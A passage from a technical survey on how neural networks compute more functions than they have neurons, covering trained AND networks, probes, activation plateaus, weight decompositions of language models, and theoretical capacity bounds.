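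Sharing may matter more for the number of separate mechanisms in a network. In very early results from splitting the weights of GPT-2 Small into simple components, a layer rarely had more components than neurons. A single component that handled every route to "Paris" would leave fewer parts to study, but its weights would still have to store all of those routes.

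## What trained networks have been found to do

Three claims about a trained network are easy to confuse. A function such as "is in French and mentions a dog" is readable if researchers can fit a probe that recovers it from a layer's activations. A layer computes the function with shared neurons if the neurons that produce it also serve other functions. The network uses the function if later layers depend on its value, so that changing the value changes the output.

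A network can meet any of these conditions without meeting the others. A layer of random weights makes many functions readable even if nothing uses them. A network can use an AND that has its own neuron. Functions can also share neurons when there are enough for each function to have its own, and then the sharing saves no neurons. Shi and colleagues grade evidence about features on a six-level scale. A successful probe ranks near the bottom, and evidence near the top requires researchers to change the feature and measure the effect on the network's behaviour.

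### A network trained on every AND

The clearest case of a trained layer computing more functions than it has neurons is Newgas's universal AND network, which computes the ANDs of 4,950 pairs of inputs with 1,000 neurons. Almost every pair is inactive on any given input, so Newgas weighted the training loss so that pairs with zero, one and two active members count equally. The read-offs have about ten million weights, so the network is limited only by its number of neurons, not by its parameter count.

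In a typical trained neuron, about three-quarters of the input weights are near 0.1 and the rest are near −0.25. For any two features x and y, the layer therefore has four kinds of neuron, depending on which of these weights each feature has. The table gives their outputs when the bias is 0.05 and no other feature is active.

| Active | A: both weights 0.1 | B: 0.1 for x, −0.25 for y | C: −0.25 for x, 0.1 for y | D: both −0.25 | AND = 4(A − B − C + D) | XOR = 20/3 × (B + C − 2D) |
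|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| x only | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| y only | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

No column is a linear combination of the other three, so a suitable read-off can give any function of x and y, including XOR, which the network was not trained to output. The s/√n estimate of the error from other active features relies on approximations that Newgas did not prove.

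Even with 4,950 neurons, enough for one per pair, training spread every AND over the whole layer. Newgas attributes this partly to weight decay, a standard training penalty on large weights, which favours many small contributions over a few large ones. The pattern depends on sparsity, though. With about ten or more active features, and especially when there were no more neurons than features, training often failed to learn the ANDs. Some networks output roughly 0.4(x + y), a linear guess. In others, training left the first layer at its random starting values and changed only the read-offs.

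Random first layers already did fairly well in Newgas's sparse experiments, so that second outcome is less of a failure than it sounds. The set-up also required the network to output the AND of every pair, so it can't show which ANDs a network would compute without that requirement.

### Codes in the signs of the weights

Adler and colleagues trained networks with far fewer outputs. One network had 16 inputs, 16 neurons and a single output, which had to be true if at least one of eight ANDs was true. Each input belonged to exactly one AND, and the training data did not specify which inputs were paired.

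The trained weight matrix looked like noise until the researchers put partner inputs side by side and kept only the neurons with a positive weight to the output. Partners had almost identical patterns of positive and negative weights to these neurons. Inputs 3 and 11, for example, both had positive weights to neurons 0, 4, 6, 10, 12 and 15. These neurons also had clearly negative biases, so they responded mainly when both partners were on. This pattern is the output channel of Adler and Shavit's construction, with uneven weights in place of 0s and 1s.

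Inputs 3 and 4 are not partners, but their codes share neurons 0 and 4, so together they produce a weak false signal. Neurons with a negative weight to the output counteract it. Partners tend to have weights of opposite sign into these neurons, so a complete pair roughly cancels, while a mismatched pair can switch the neuron on. The small network that recognised athletes' names detected wrong combinations in a similar way.

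The researchers also used the signs to work backwards from the weights to the formulas. They matched each input with the other input whose weights had the most similar pattern, ignoring sign. When the network had enough training data to generalise well, this recovered nearly every formula in full without running the network.

Adler and colleagues trained networks with 32 inputs and 16, 32 or 64 neurons on formulas with 2 to 64 ANDs of four inputs each. Errors began to appear when there were about as many ANDs as neurons. For each AND, the researchers counted the neurons that push the output toward "true" and have positive weights from all four of its inputs. With 64 neurons and four ANDs, each AND had about 14 such neurons on average. Errors appeared when the average fell below 1.5 to 2.

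A simple estimate gives about 2 neurons per AND, almost exactly what the trained networks reached. About half the neurons push the output toward "true", and about half of their weights are positive, so a network with 32 neurons and 32 inputs has about 256 positive weights available. Each AND uses four of them in every neuron of its code. With 32 ANDs, that allows 256/(4 × 32) = 2 neurons per AND. The researchers reported that the networks had no alternative method, or "Plan B", past that point.

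The estimate is not a strict ceiling, because it assumes that each positive weight serves only one AND. With 32 ANDs of four inputs, each input appears in four of them on average. At 64 ANDs, even random signs would match the estimate. The failure also occurs far below the limit from counting parameters. The first layer of the largest network has 2,048 weights, or about 16,000 bits at 8 bits each, while a list of 64 four-input ANDs takes less than 1,000 bits. Training may have missed better solutions, or this kind of code may be inefficient at small sizes.

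Adler and colleagues acknowledge that these networks do not really achieve superposition, since errors start when the ANDs outnumber the neurons. The first network had twice as many neurons as ANDs, yet each AND still used several neurons that it shared with other ANDs. The researchers suggest that there are many more ways to arrange overlapping codes than separate ones, so training is more likely to produce overlapping codes. If so, neurons that respond to several unrelated things do not by themselves show that the network has too few neurons.

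The codes explain most, but not all, of what such networks do. In a toy vision task, a network with 128 neurons had to detect four consecutive 1s in a string of 128 bits. Such a run can start in 125 places, so there was again about one neuron per feature. Each place had a code of about 13 neurons, and pairs of codes shared about two. When Adler and colleagues classified inputs using only these codes, they got about 7% false positives and 8% false negatives, compared with 0.7% and 1.7% for the full network. The codes also identified the exact set of runs on 83% of inputs, although the network had learned only to report whether a run was present.

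### Why a successful probe is weak evidence

In a language model, nobody knows in advance which functions to look for. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* by Wes Gurnee and colleagues (2023), an early search, used probes that could read only a few neurons at a time. For compound words such as "social security", some early-layer neurons responded to the compound and also to many unrelated phrases. Several such neurons together identified a compound better than one alone. Recognizing a compound takes an AND, since neither "social" nor "security" is enough, and this is the pattern that ANDs computed by shared neurons should produce. The probes don't show whether later layers read the compounds from these neurons, or whether there are more compounds than neurons.

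In a 2024 post that Newgas discusses, Sam Marks observed that language models commonly have directions from which a probe can read the XOR of two features. A weighted sum of the two features can't compute their XOR, and its best approximation is to output ½ every time. Some nonlinear step must therefore have made the XOR readable, even for pairs of features whose XOR seems useless.

Marks worried about what this means for probes in general. Suppose researchers train a probe for "is in French" only on texts that don't mention dogs. The probe could learn either "French" or "French XOR dog", because the two always agree on those texts. They always disagree on texts that mention dogs, so a probe that had learned the XOR would be wrong on every one.

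Newgas's network could explain both the XORs and why probes usually generalise anyway. A layer that computes ANDs with dense weights makes XORs readable as a by-product. But the absolute values of the read-off weights for the XOR in the table add up to about 27, compared with about 13 for x alone. Fitting a probe usually involves a penalty on large weights, which favours the plain feature, although Newgas notes that some penalties can favour the XOR instead.

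The random-layer theorem of Hänni and colleagues shows the same thing for ANDs, since an untrained layer passes the probe test for every pair of features. If a network computed every function that a probe can read from it, 1,000 random neurons would compute 4,950 ANDs, as many XORs and many other functions. Comparing a probe's accuracy with its accuracy on an untrained network of the same shape would remove part of this problem, but it wouldn't show that the network uses the function.

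Testing whether a network uses a feature requires intervening on it. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Smith, 2025) split the weights of GPT-2 Small into simple pieces, but only for the sentences "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of basketball" and "Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf". In the first fully connected layer, two pieces were active only for Bryant's name and one only for Woods's. Removing the directions of one athlete's pieces from the original weights sharply reduced the probability of the right sport for that athlete and had little effect on the other. Without the direction for Woods, the model could still name him as golf's most famous athlete.

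So the model uses those directions. The experiment doesn't show how many other functions share the same neurons. Christensen and Smith also note earlier work in which researchers changed a fact by editing a part of the model that did not store it.

### Plateaus in the activations

In theory, errors in a deep circuit grow from layer to layer unless something removes them. If a network computes in superposition over many layers, small disturbances to its activations should therefore have little effect. In 2024, Stefan Heimersheim and Jake Mendel reported this behaviour in GPT-2. When they moved an activation vector slightly, the later layers hardly responded until the change passed a certain size. They called these flat regions activation plateaus. Later work found that the plateaus become more pronounced with more layers between the disturbance and the measurement, and that the fully connected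 layers produce most of the effect.

A plateau alone is weak evidence about features, because a network could be robust to every perturbation. Error correction for computing in superposition must suppress the mixtures of stray values that interference produces while letting real features through. In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested for this selectivity. They rotated an activation in an early layer towards a chosen direction, keeping its length fixed, and recorded the angle at which the second-to-last layer's response passed a threshold. They did this for pairs of directions and for mixtures of each pair.

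Suppose the plateau ends at a disturbance of size 1 along either "gender" or "wealth". If only the overall size matters, an equal mixture of the two also ends the plateau at size 1. If each feature has its own separate threshold, the mixture has to reach 1 along both, for a total size of √2, or about 1.41. An exponent r describes these two cases and those in between, with the mixture ending the plateau at size 2^(½ − 1/r). An exponent of 2 means no selectivity, and an infinite one means fully separate thresholds.

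The researchers compared candidate feature directions with controls in Gemma-2-9B, an open model with nine billion parameters:

| Directions | Median exponent | Mean (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between matched prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home" | 2.30 | 2.42 (2.29–2.62) |
| Directions from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that learns candidate features from activations | 2.19 | 2.28 (2.14–2.47) |
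| Directions chosen to have a large effect on later layers | 2.16 | 2.21 (2.01–2.42) |
| Differences between random prompts | 2.02 | 2.05 (2.00–2.10) |
| Random directions | 2.02 | 2.03 (2.00–2.07) |
| Directions in which activations vary most | 1.97 | 2.03 (1.94–2.12) |

The result for matched prompts held in five other open models. The exponent is above 2, which matters because at exactly 2 the response can single out at most as many directions as the activation space has dimensions. That is too few if features are in superposition.

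The effect is small, however, since an exponent of 2.3 means that an equal mixture has to be only about 5% larger than a pure direction to end the plateau. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim argue that the true exponent is probably higher, because their directions only approximate the model's features. In a toy network built to remove noise from 4 to 16 times as many features as it has neurons, the true feature directions gave exponents of 3 to 3.4. Directions with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to the true ones gave 2.3 to 2.6, about the same as in the language models. But a high exponent doesn't show that a direction is a feature, because their search for directions that maximise it found some that did not otherwise behave like features.

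They also discuss other explanations for the plateaus. The model could have become generally robust during training, for reasons unrelated to interference. Or the later layers might pull activations back towards the region they occupy on ordinary text, without treating individual features as fixed directions.

A later study, *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues, 2026), fits this broader reading. The researchers moved activations around circles centred on the origin and measured how quickly the output of a block of layers changed along the way. In models with seven to eight billion parameters, activations from real text sat in slow stretches, or basins. Between two real activations there was usually a fast stretch, which pushes them apart. Pairs of synthetic activations with the same mean and covariance as real ones usually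 shared a basin. The height of the barrier between the two activations in a pair distinguished real pairs from synthetic ones with a score of 0.94 to 0.996, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

These basins can also help steer a model's output. English, Chinese and Greek text occupied separate basins. Researchers can push a model from English towards Chinese by adding a fixed vector to its activations, but Finlayson and colleagues adjusted the size of the push so that each activation landed in the Chinese basin. On general web text, this raised the share of Chinese next tokens from 75% to 78%.

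The correction layer of Hänni and colleagues would produce separate basins, since it rounds every valid combination of features to its own flat region. But a network trained to be robust could have them too, even if it computed no more functions than it had neurons. The selectivity test is more specific to superposition, but its effect is the weaker of the two.

### How many pieces a language model has

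Plateaus and probes don't show how many computations a model performs. One way to count them is to split the model's weights into rank-one pieces, each of which reads one direction of its input and writes one direction of output. If a model came close to computing n² functions with n neurons, one might expect far more pieces than neurons. Early results for GPT-2 Small suggest otherwise, and Lucius Bushnaq, who reported them, doubted that any real model comes near the theoretical limit of about one circuit per weight.

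A decomposition of a different model is consistent with his conclusion. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) trained a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters and 3,072 neurons per layer, and decomposed all 24 weight matrices in its attention and fully connected layers.

| Layer | Pieces in use, over six matrices | Pieces needed per token, on average |
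|---|---|---|
| First | 3,709 | 45 |
| Second | 848 | 19 |
| Third | 1,943 | 50 |
| Fourth | 3,472 | 92 |
| Whole model | 9,972 | 205 |

The model has fewer pieces than its 12,288 neurons, even though the count includes pieces from attention. Two layers have slightly more pieces than neurons, but only two of the six matrices in a layer connect to the neurons. The decomposed matrices hold about 28 million weights, or about one piece for every 2,800 weights.

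The method had 38,912 pieces available and did not use them all. The researchers repeated the decomposition with half, twice and four times that many, and the number of pieces in use, under a stricter definition of "in use", stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 each time. Two other methods, which replace the fully connected layers with learned features, used more features whenever they had more available.

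The count could still be too low, because separate circuits can merge into one piece. Bushnaq and colleagues illustrate this with Gibson's ping-pong design, in which 64 tiny circuits fit into layers 21 neurons wide. Groups of eight circuits share the same starting or target neurons, so each group's sum is also a rank-one matrix. Their method therefore also penalises pieces that are active often, to encourage splitting. Even so, they saw signs that some pieces had two unrelated functions, depending on whether the input along the piece's direction was strongly positive or strongly negative. A commenter on the forum version of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* added that the method would have difficulty separating circuits that are all active at every position of every text.

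The pieces also leave part of the model's behaviour unexplained. Keeping only the pieces that the method marked as needed for each token raised the loss from 2.71 to between 2.94 and 3.02, a level the original model had reached after 8% to 12% of its training compute. The pieces marked as unneeded can sometimes affect the output too. When the researchers searched for the most damaging way to switch these pieces partly on or off, a short search found settings that did moderate harm, and a long search found settings that destroyed the output. Some of the lost performance could come from many small circuits that the decomposition did not find.

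The count is also weak evidence about capacity because even a matrix with no spare capacity would be expected to have fewer pieces than neurons. A matrix that connects 768 dimensions to 3,072 neurons has about 2.4 million numbers, and each piece of it has 768 + 3,072 = 3,840. By the counting argument, the matrix therefore has room for only about 600 pieces whose numbers are all chosen freely. It could reach one circuit per weight only if each circuit used very few weights, like the small networks in the ping-pong design.

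### How far this reaches

The perturbation tests cover models with up to nine billion parameters, but they measure sensitivity, not the number of functions. The only complete count is for the model with 67 million parameters. Vigouroux and Sharkey, in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, describe scaling such decompositions to large models as risky because it takes vast amounts of compute. Their alternative uses less compute, but it recovers only the pieces that process chosen inputs and puts everything else into one large remainder, so it can't give a total count.

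Bushnaq guesses that much wider models have more circuits per neuron, which would happen if capacity grows with the number of weights. Testing this would require complete decompositions of several models of different widths trained on the same text.

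## How the results compare with one another and with older theory

The results so far use different tasks and different standards of error. The table gives them as growth rates in one notation, without constant factors. Where a source gives only a width, the parameter count is the number of entries in the weight matrices at that width.

| Task | Source | Inputs / outputs in superposition | Error allowed | Active at once | Layers | Neurons per layer | Parameters |
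|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Store m′ features, compute nothing | Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma | – / yes | ε | fixed s | none | log m′ | – |
| AND of every pair of m features | Hänni and colleagues | no / yes | ε on every input | fixed s | 1 | log⁸ m/ε² | m·log⁸ m/ε² |
| The same | Hänni and colleagues | yes / yes | ε on every input | fixed s | 1 | Õ(√m/ε²) | Õ(m/ε⁴) |
| The same, random weights | Hänni and colleagues | yes / yes | about 1/√n | fixed s | 1 or 3 | m^δ for any fixed δ > 0 | m^(2δ) |
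| Boolean circuit with m features per layer and depth L | Hänni and colleagues | yes / yes | ε on nearly all inputs | s in every circuit layer | 2L | Õ(m^(2/3)·s²) | Õ(m^(4/3)·s⁴) per layer |
| Any ordered list of m′ ANDs | Adler and Shavit | yes / yes | none | 2 | constant | √m′·log m′ | m′·log² m′ |
| The same, lower bound | Adler and Shavit | either | any fixed share of test inputs below half | 2 | constant | √(m′·log m′) | m′·log m′ bits |
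| T small networks of width w | Linsefors and Bushnaq | yes / yes | small, by a noise estimate | z networks | as in the small networks | Õ(zw√T) | Õ(z²w²T) per layer |
| One of T small networks at a time | Gibson | yes / yes | none | 1 network | two more than the small networks | about (w + 1)√T | about (w + 1)²T per layer |

### Why the widths do not form a ranking

The layers that compute every pair need far fewer neurons than the other designs, but they compute one fixed function, while a network for an arbitrary list of ANDs has to hold that list in its weights. A million features make about 500 billion pairs. Leaving out logarithms and ε, a layer of 1,000 neurons makes all of these ANDs readable, while the design for an arbitrary list of 500 billion ANDs needs about 700,000 neurons.

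The mismatch is easier to see in the parameter column, where the layer of 1,000 neurons has a million weights, or one for every 500,000 ANDs. By the counting argument, no network could compute an arbitrary list of ANDs with so few weights per AND. The table also leaves out the read-offs, which for all pairs would be 500 billion vectors with 1,000 entries each. Shi and colleagues argue that a fair comparison must count encoding, read-offs, precision, sparsity and depth in the same way for every result.

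The results also differ in whether their guarantees cover every input or only most inputs. With 1,000 features and at most three active, there are about 167 million possible inputs. A guarantee for all but one in a million would allow about 167 failures, which someone who could see the weights might search for. When s is fixed, the designer can choose weights that avoid such failures, so this difference matters mainly when s grows with m. It can't explain how a design gets below the lower bound for lists, because that bound applies even to designs that make mistakes on almost half of the test inputs.

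Which design needs fewer neurons depends on the number of active features, s. With a million features, a million gates and two active features, the formula for Boolean circuits gives 40,000 neurons and the formula for lists of ANDs gives about 14,000, ignoring constants. With ten active features, the circuit formula gives a million neurons. The list design then needs extra copies, which multiply its width by s·2^s·log m and bring it to about 2 billion. Neither design saves any neurons with ten active features, and the exact crossing point is unclear because the circuit formula also leaves out logarithms. But the list design eventually needs more neurons, because its width grows as 2^s rather than s². In return, it gives exact answers on every permitted input.

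### Whether the limit is n^(3/2) or n² features

Hänni and colleagues' deep networks can handle about n^(3/2) features per layer, and Adler and Shavit's can handle nearly n². Borobia and colleagues trace the difference to how accurate each layer's output is guaranteed to be. In Hänni and colleagues' networks, each layer passes on approximate readings with errors of at least about 1/√n, which the correction layer can round away only up to about n^(3/2) features. Adler and Shavit's networks return every neuron to exactly 0 or 1 after each stage, so the minimum error of linear read-offs doesn't limit what they pass on.

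On this account, n^(3/2) is a property of one published design, and Borobia and colleagues say that it is not an impossibility result. Hänni and colleagues themselves guessed, without proof, that networks can probably compute with around n² features.

A cutoff can identify active features even when linear read-offs are noisy. Borobia and colleagues assigned n² features random directions in a space of n neurons and counted a feature as active if its read-off was at least ½. With 256 neurons, 65,536 features and two of them active, this method classified every feature correctly in at least 95% of trials, although the typical read-off error was 0.088. A cutoff of 0.6 worked for up to four active features. They also proved that the number of active features can grow almost in proportion to n, as n/log n. But a network of ordinary size has too few units to apply a cutoff to every feature.

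Shi and colleagues object that exact read-offs can't be the whole explanation, since a cutoff makes ε-linear read-offs exact too. Their objection seems right, especially since the correction layer of Hänni and colleagues also rounds its neurons.

Code length seems to matter more. Suppose a layer has 100,000 neurons and a million features, one of them active. Both designs have a typical read-off error of about 1/√n, or 0.003, which is the floor. The correction layer gives each feature a code of about √n neurons, or 316, so each neuron adds up about 3,160 readings. In Adler and Shavit's design, a code of 20 neurons is enough, and each neuron adds up only 200. The noise on a neuron grows with the square root of the number of readings, so it is about four times larger with the long codes. As the layer grows, the long codes lengthen in proportion to √n and the short ones only in proportion to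 log m. That difference accounts for the gap between n^(3/2) and n², up to logarithmic factors.

The ε-linear standard rules out short codes because it depends only on the largest error. With codes of 20 neurons, few inactive features have nonzero readings, and nearly all of those readings are 0.05. A proof that uses only the 0.05 bound on each reading has to allow for noise of about 0.05 × √200 ≈ 0.7 on each neuron, which is too much to round away. But on average fewer than one of the 200 readings has any error, and the total error is usually 0 or 0.05. Long codes spread the error evenly, which minimizes the largest error but makes every neuron read more features.

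For lists of ANDs with two active features, the capacity of n neurons therefore lies between about n²/log² n and n²/log n. Borobia and colleagues describe the remaining logarithmic factor as an open problem.

### Memorising every answer

Theorists studied how many arbitrary input–output pairs a network can store before they studied superposition. Adler and Shavit cite a theorem by Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), who showed that a ReLU network can memorise Q pairs with about √Q parameters, ignoring logarithmic factors, or about 1,000 parameters for a million pairs.

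This doesn't violate the counting bound, because the parameters have to be extremely precise. The network needs about Q bits in total, here a million, so each of its 1,000 parameters must hold about 1,000 bits. Storing the same million bits in 8-bit weights would take 125,000 parameters.

A network could also compute a list of ANDs by memorising the right answer for every possible input. With 1,000 features and exactly two active, there are 499,500 inputs, so the table of answers takes at least about 500,000 bits. Specifying a list of 1,000 ANDs takes only 19,000 bits. With three active features, the table grows to 166 million entries, while the list stays the same length. Adler and Shavit calculate that memorisation needs about m^(s/2) neurons for m features with s active. With two of 1,000 features active, that is already 1,000 neurons, or one for every AND.

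The table is wasteful because it treats each answer as unrelated to the others. If a network has the right answers for "French and dog" and "French and recipe", it needs no further information to handle a French recipe about a dog. The known lower bounds on memorisation also don't apply to ANDs, because the answers to a list of ANDs can't be arbitrary. Facts such as capitals and athletes' sports mostly have no such pattern, so memorisation is a better model for them.

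A table is possible only because sparsity reduces the number of inputs from 2^m to about m^s, but the exponent still depends on s. The constructions for ANDs instead use sparsity to keep interference low, so they avoid listing the inputs.

### VC dimension

The Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, or VC dimension, measures how flexible a network is. It is the largest number of inputs for which the network can produce every possible pattern of yes-or-no answers by adjusting its weights. A straight line in the plane can separate three points that form a triangle in every possible way, but it can't do this for any set of four points, so its VC dimension is 3.

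For a ReLU network with W parameters, the VC dimension is at most about W². Memorising Q arbitrary yes-or-no answers requires a VC dimension of at least Q, and therefore at least about √Q parameters. The construction by Vardi and colleagues is close to this limit.

These bounds depend on the activation function. A neuron that computes the sine of its input can produce any pattern of answers on any number of suitably chosen points with a single adjustable weight, so its VC dimension is infinite. Adler and Shavit's counting bound still applies in this case because it counts bits, and the weight would need at least Q bits to select one of 2^Q patterns. However, the bound limits the number of neurons only under its assumption about precision.

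For ReLU networks of fixed depth, combining Adler and Shavit's argument with the standard proof of the VC bounds removes the need to assume limited parameter precision. That proof shows that W parameters, however precise, can produce at most about 2^(c·W·log K) different patterns of answers to K yes-or-no questions, where c is a constant. Adler and Shavit's test has m′ outputs on each of m′ inputs, so K is m′², and the network must be able to produce m′! patterns. Since log(m′!) grows as m′·log m′, the logarithms cancel and W must be at least proportional to m′. The width must then be at least proportional to √m′. Unlimited precision can therefore lower the bound on neurons only by a factor of about √(log m′).

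The VC dimension of a single output would not have revealed this limit. If exactly two features are active, the AND of any given pair is true on exactly one input, so the VC dimension is 1, however many features there are. Without sparsity it could be as high as 18 for 1,000 features.

### Threshold circuits

Complexity theorists have for decades studied threshold circuits, an older model of neural networks built from threshold gates. Adler and Shavit's network is nearly a threshold circuit, since one threshold gate can replace each two-layer rounding step. In these terms, they showed that two layers of about √m′·log m′ gates can compute any list of m′ ANDs when two features are active, with both the inputs and outputs compressed.

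Adler and Shavit's lower bound also has a precedent in circuit theory. In 1949, Claude Shannon compared the number of circuits with the number of Boolean functions and concluded that almost every function of many inputs needs a very large circuit. He didn't identify a particular function that needs one, just as Adler and Shavit don't identify a particular list.

### The Orthogonal Vectors Conjecture

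Every construction in the table relies on sparsity. Adler and Shavit report a reason to think that a single layer needs it, which they credit to a personal communication from the complexity theorist Ryan Williams. If a single layer could compute m′ ANDs on inputs with any number of active features using o(m′/log m′) neurons, the Orthogonal Vectors Conjecture would be false. Here o(m′/log m′) means that the number of neurons becomes vanishingly small compared with m′/log m′ as m′ grows. For a million ANDs, m′/log m′ is about 50,000 with logarithms to base 2.

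The conjecture concerns the problem of deciding, given two lists of N vectors whose entries are 0 or 1, whether some vector from one list is orthogonal to some vector from the other, meaning that they never both have a 1 in the same position. Checking every pair takes about N² steps. The conjecture is that no method is much faster, even when the vectors are short. Formally, for every δ > 0 there is a constant c such that no algorithm solves the problem in N^(2−δ) steps for vectors with c·log N entries. This follows from the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis, a common assumption about how long it takes to decide whether a logical formula can be made true. The February 2026 version of Adler and Shavit's paper still treats the orthogonal vectors conjecture as open.

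The link to neural networks is that two binary vectors a and b are orthogonal exactly when the ANDs of their matching entries are all 0. Suppose a narrow layer computes those ANDs using whole-number weights of moderate size. Each neuron adds a weighted sum of a's entries to a weighted sum of b's entries. This total can take only a modest number of values, so a layer with few neurons has few possible combinations of totals.

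An algorithm could go through the combinations for which every AND is 0. For each one, it would work out what each vector b contributes, then look up whether some vector a supplies exactly the rest. With sorted lists, this takes only slightly more than N steps. If the layer has o(d/log d) neurons for vectors with d entries, and d is proportional to log N, then the number of combinations grows more slowly than any power of N. The whole search would take barely more than N steps. (To avoid a long search for the network itself, one could find a small layer for a fixed number of entries and repeat it.)

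For weights of limited size, however, a counting argument rules out such a layer without any conjecture. For example, if any combination of 2,000 features may be active, 1,000 ANDs on separate pairs of them can come out in 2^1000 ways, so the layer has to pass on at least 1,000 bits. With weights of −1, 0 or 1, each neuron's total has at most 2,001 possible values, or about 11 bits, so the layer needs at least 92 neurons. Adding more layers afterwards doesn't lower this minimum.

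If the read-offs are linear, a stronger limit holds at any precision. Let each feature be active with probability one half. The 1,000 ANDs are then uncorrelated, and each has a variance of 3/16. Weighted sums of n neurons can reproduce the full variance of at most n uncorrelated quantities. Reading every AND to within ε on every input therefore takes at least m′·(1 − 16ε²/3) neurons. For ε = 0.1, this is 947 neurons for 1,000 ANDs, so sharing neurons saves at most 53. The conjecture seems to add to these limits only for layers with very precise weights and nonlinear read-offs.

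Sparsity removes both obstacles. With two of the 2,000 features active, at most one of the 1,000 ANDs is true, so there are only 1,001 possible outcomes, which take about 10 bits to encode instead of 1,000. Each AND is also 0 on nearly every input, so the read-offs have almost no variance to reproduce.

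## How realistic the sparse Boolean model is

Besides sparsity, the theorems assume that features are on or off, that each has its own direction, and that networks are wide, plain stacks of ReLU layers. Adler and Shavit acknowledge that their model leaves out the continuous values of modern networks and that the resources it needs grow exponentially with the number of active features. They defend these simplifications as a way to isolate interference, the central difficulty. Hänni and colleagues list similar limits and add that their view of neural computation could be "thoroughly confused".

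This defence of the sparse Boolean model works better for the lower bound than for the constructions. A network that must handle graded values and a hundred active features usually must also handle inputs with only two active on-or-off features, so the counting limit still applies to it. But a construction that keeps errors small on sparse Boolean inputs can fail to do so on richer ones.

### On-or-off features

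The constructions need binary features for two steps, computing ANDs and rounding. ReLU(x + y − 1) is an exact AND only when x and y are 0 or 1. Rounding removes errors only because the designer knows which values are allowed. Rounding 0.94 to 1 would introduce an error if the feature's true value were 0.94.

Networks do compute with graded values. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to predict the compass direction of one US city from another, without giving it any coordinates. A linear map from the network's internal vector for each city predicted the coordinates of cities held out from the fit, with a score of 0.98 out of 1. Keeping only the coordinate part of these vectors lowered the network's accuracy from 98% to 93%, while removing only that part lowered it to 22%.

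The evidence from language models is less clear. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) found that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B arrange the days of the week in a circle and use the circle to compute sums such as "two days after Monday". It also reported that the circles represent time continuously, which would make the day a graded quantity.

In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested whether Llama-3.1-8B represents weekdays as discrete states or as positions on a continuous circle. They fitted a smooth closed curve through the average activations for the seven days. When they moved an early layer's activation along the curve in equal steps, the output barely changed near each day and changed quickly in between. Clock times shifted the activation by at most 6.3 degrees around the circle, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart.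 Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, but a move of the same size off the curve changed it by more than an hour. The weekdays therefore look more like seven on-or-off states than positions on a continuous circle. Gupta and colleagues note that weekdays are already discrete, and they did not test continuous concepts such as colour.

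A few constructions already handle continuous values. The 50-neuron network trained on the fourth power of the error computes ReLU functions of continuous inputs, but only in a single layer. Gibson's ping-pong design can run any small network, but only one at a time. The rotation test ran several small networks at once, but noise overwhelmed the computation within a few layers.

A designer could instead write each graded value in binary. A precision of one part in 256 takes eight on-or-off features, of which about four are active on average. Twenty-five graded values would then add about 100 active features, far more than the sharpest proofs allow.

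### Few active features

The best estimates of how many features are active come from sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. For the small model Gemma-2-2B, *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) lists published autoencoders with about 36 to 121 active units per token. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives an average close to 100 for the standard versions.

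These figures partly reflect a setting that researchers choose. Google's model card for a newer set, *gemma scope 2 4b it*, lists targets of 10–20, 30–60 or 60–150 active units. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, showed why the usual quality measure cannot determine the right number. They built artificial data from 50 known features, with 11 active on average, and trained an autoencoder that allowed only five. Its reconstruction error was 2.73, while a dictionary of the true features had an error of 4.88 under the same limit. The autoencoder's error was lower because it mixed correlated features together. They concluded that most commonly used autoencoders allow too few active units, so the true numbers may be higher.

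The theorems also assume a limit on how many features are active at once, not on the average number. If 100 features were active on average and each switched on independently, about two tokens in a million would have more than 150 active. Such tokens would be more common if features tended to occur together.

The table shows how sensitive the two main designs for deep computation are to s. The last two columns give the number of features at which each design starts to need fewer neurons than features, ignoring constants and logarithms.

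| Active features (s) | Circuit design: factor s² | List-of-ANDs design: factor s·2ˢ | Circuit design saves neurons above | List design saves neurons above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 8 (not needed, since the basic version covers s = 2) | 64 | – |
| 10 | 100 | 10,240 | 1 million | 100 million |
| 50 | 2,500 | 5.6 × 10¹⁶ | 16 billion | 3 × 10³³ |

At 50 active features, neither design is practical. But the exponential factor may be avoidable because, as Adler and Shavit note, most of the list design works for any fixed number of active features. If no feature fed more than √m′ ANDs, the design would not need the neuron that detects two very influential features, and its width would probably grow much more slowly with s.

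Storage is less sensitive. For a million features with 100 of them active and an error of 0.25, the guarantee for every input requires about 10 million neurons, but Vompa's guarantee for typical inputs requires only about 61,000.

### Features that are almost always on

Some features are not sparse. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied dense units in sparse autoencoders, meaning units that fire on more than 10% of tokens. To check whether training the autoencoder creates dense units, they removed the directions of these units from Gemma 2 2B's activations and trained a new autoencoder on what was left. Almost no dense units appeared. When they instead removed the directions of an equal number of sparse units, dense units did appear.

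Some of the dense units track position in a sentence or paragraph, whether a word carries meaning, or the first letter of the next token. Sun and colleagues explained fewer than half of them and suspect that some are blends of sparse features. Labels for such units can also be misleading. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) describes a unit labelled "mentions of climate change" that fires on over 96% of tokens.

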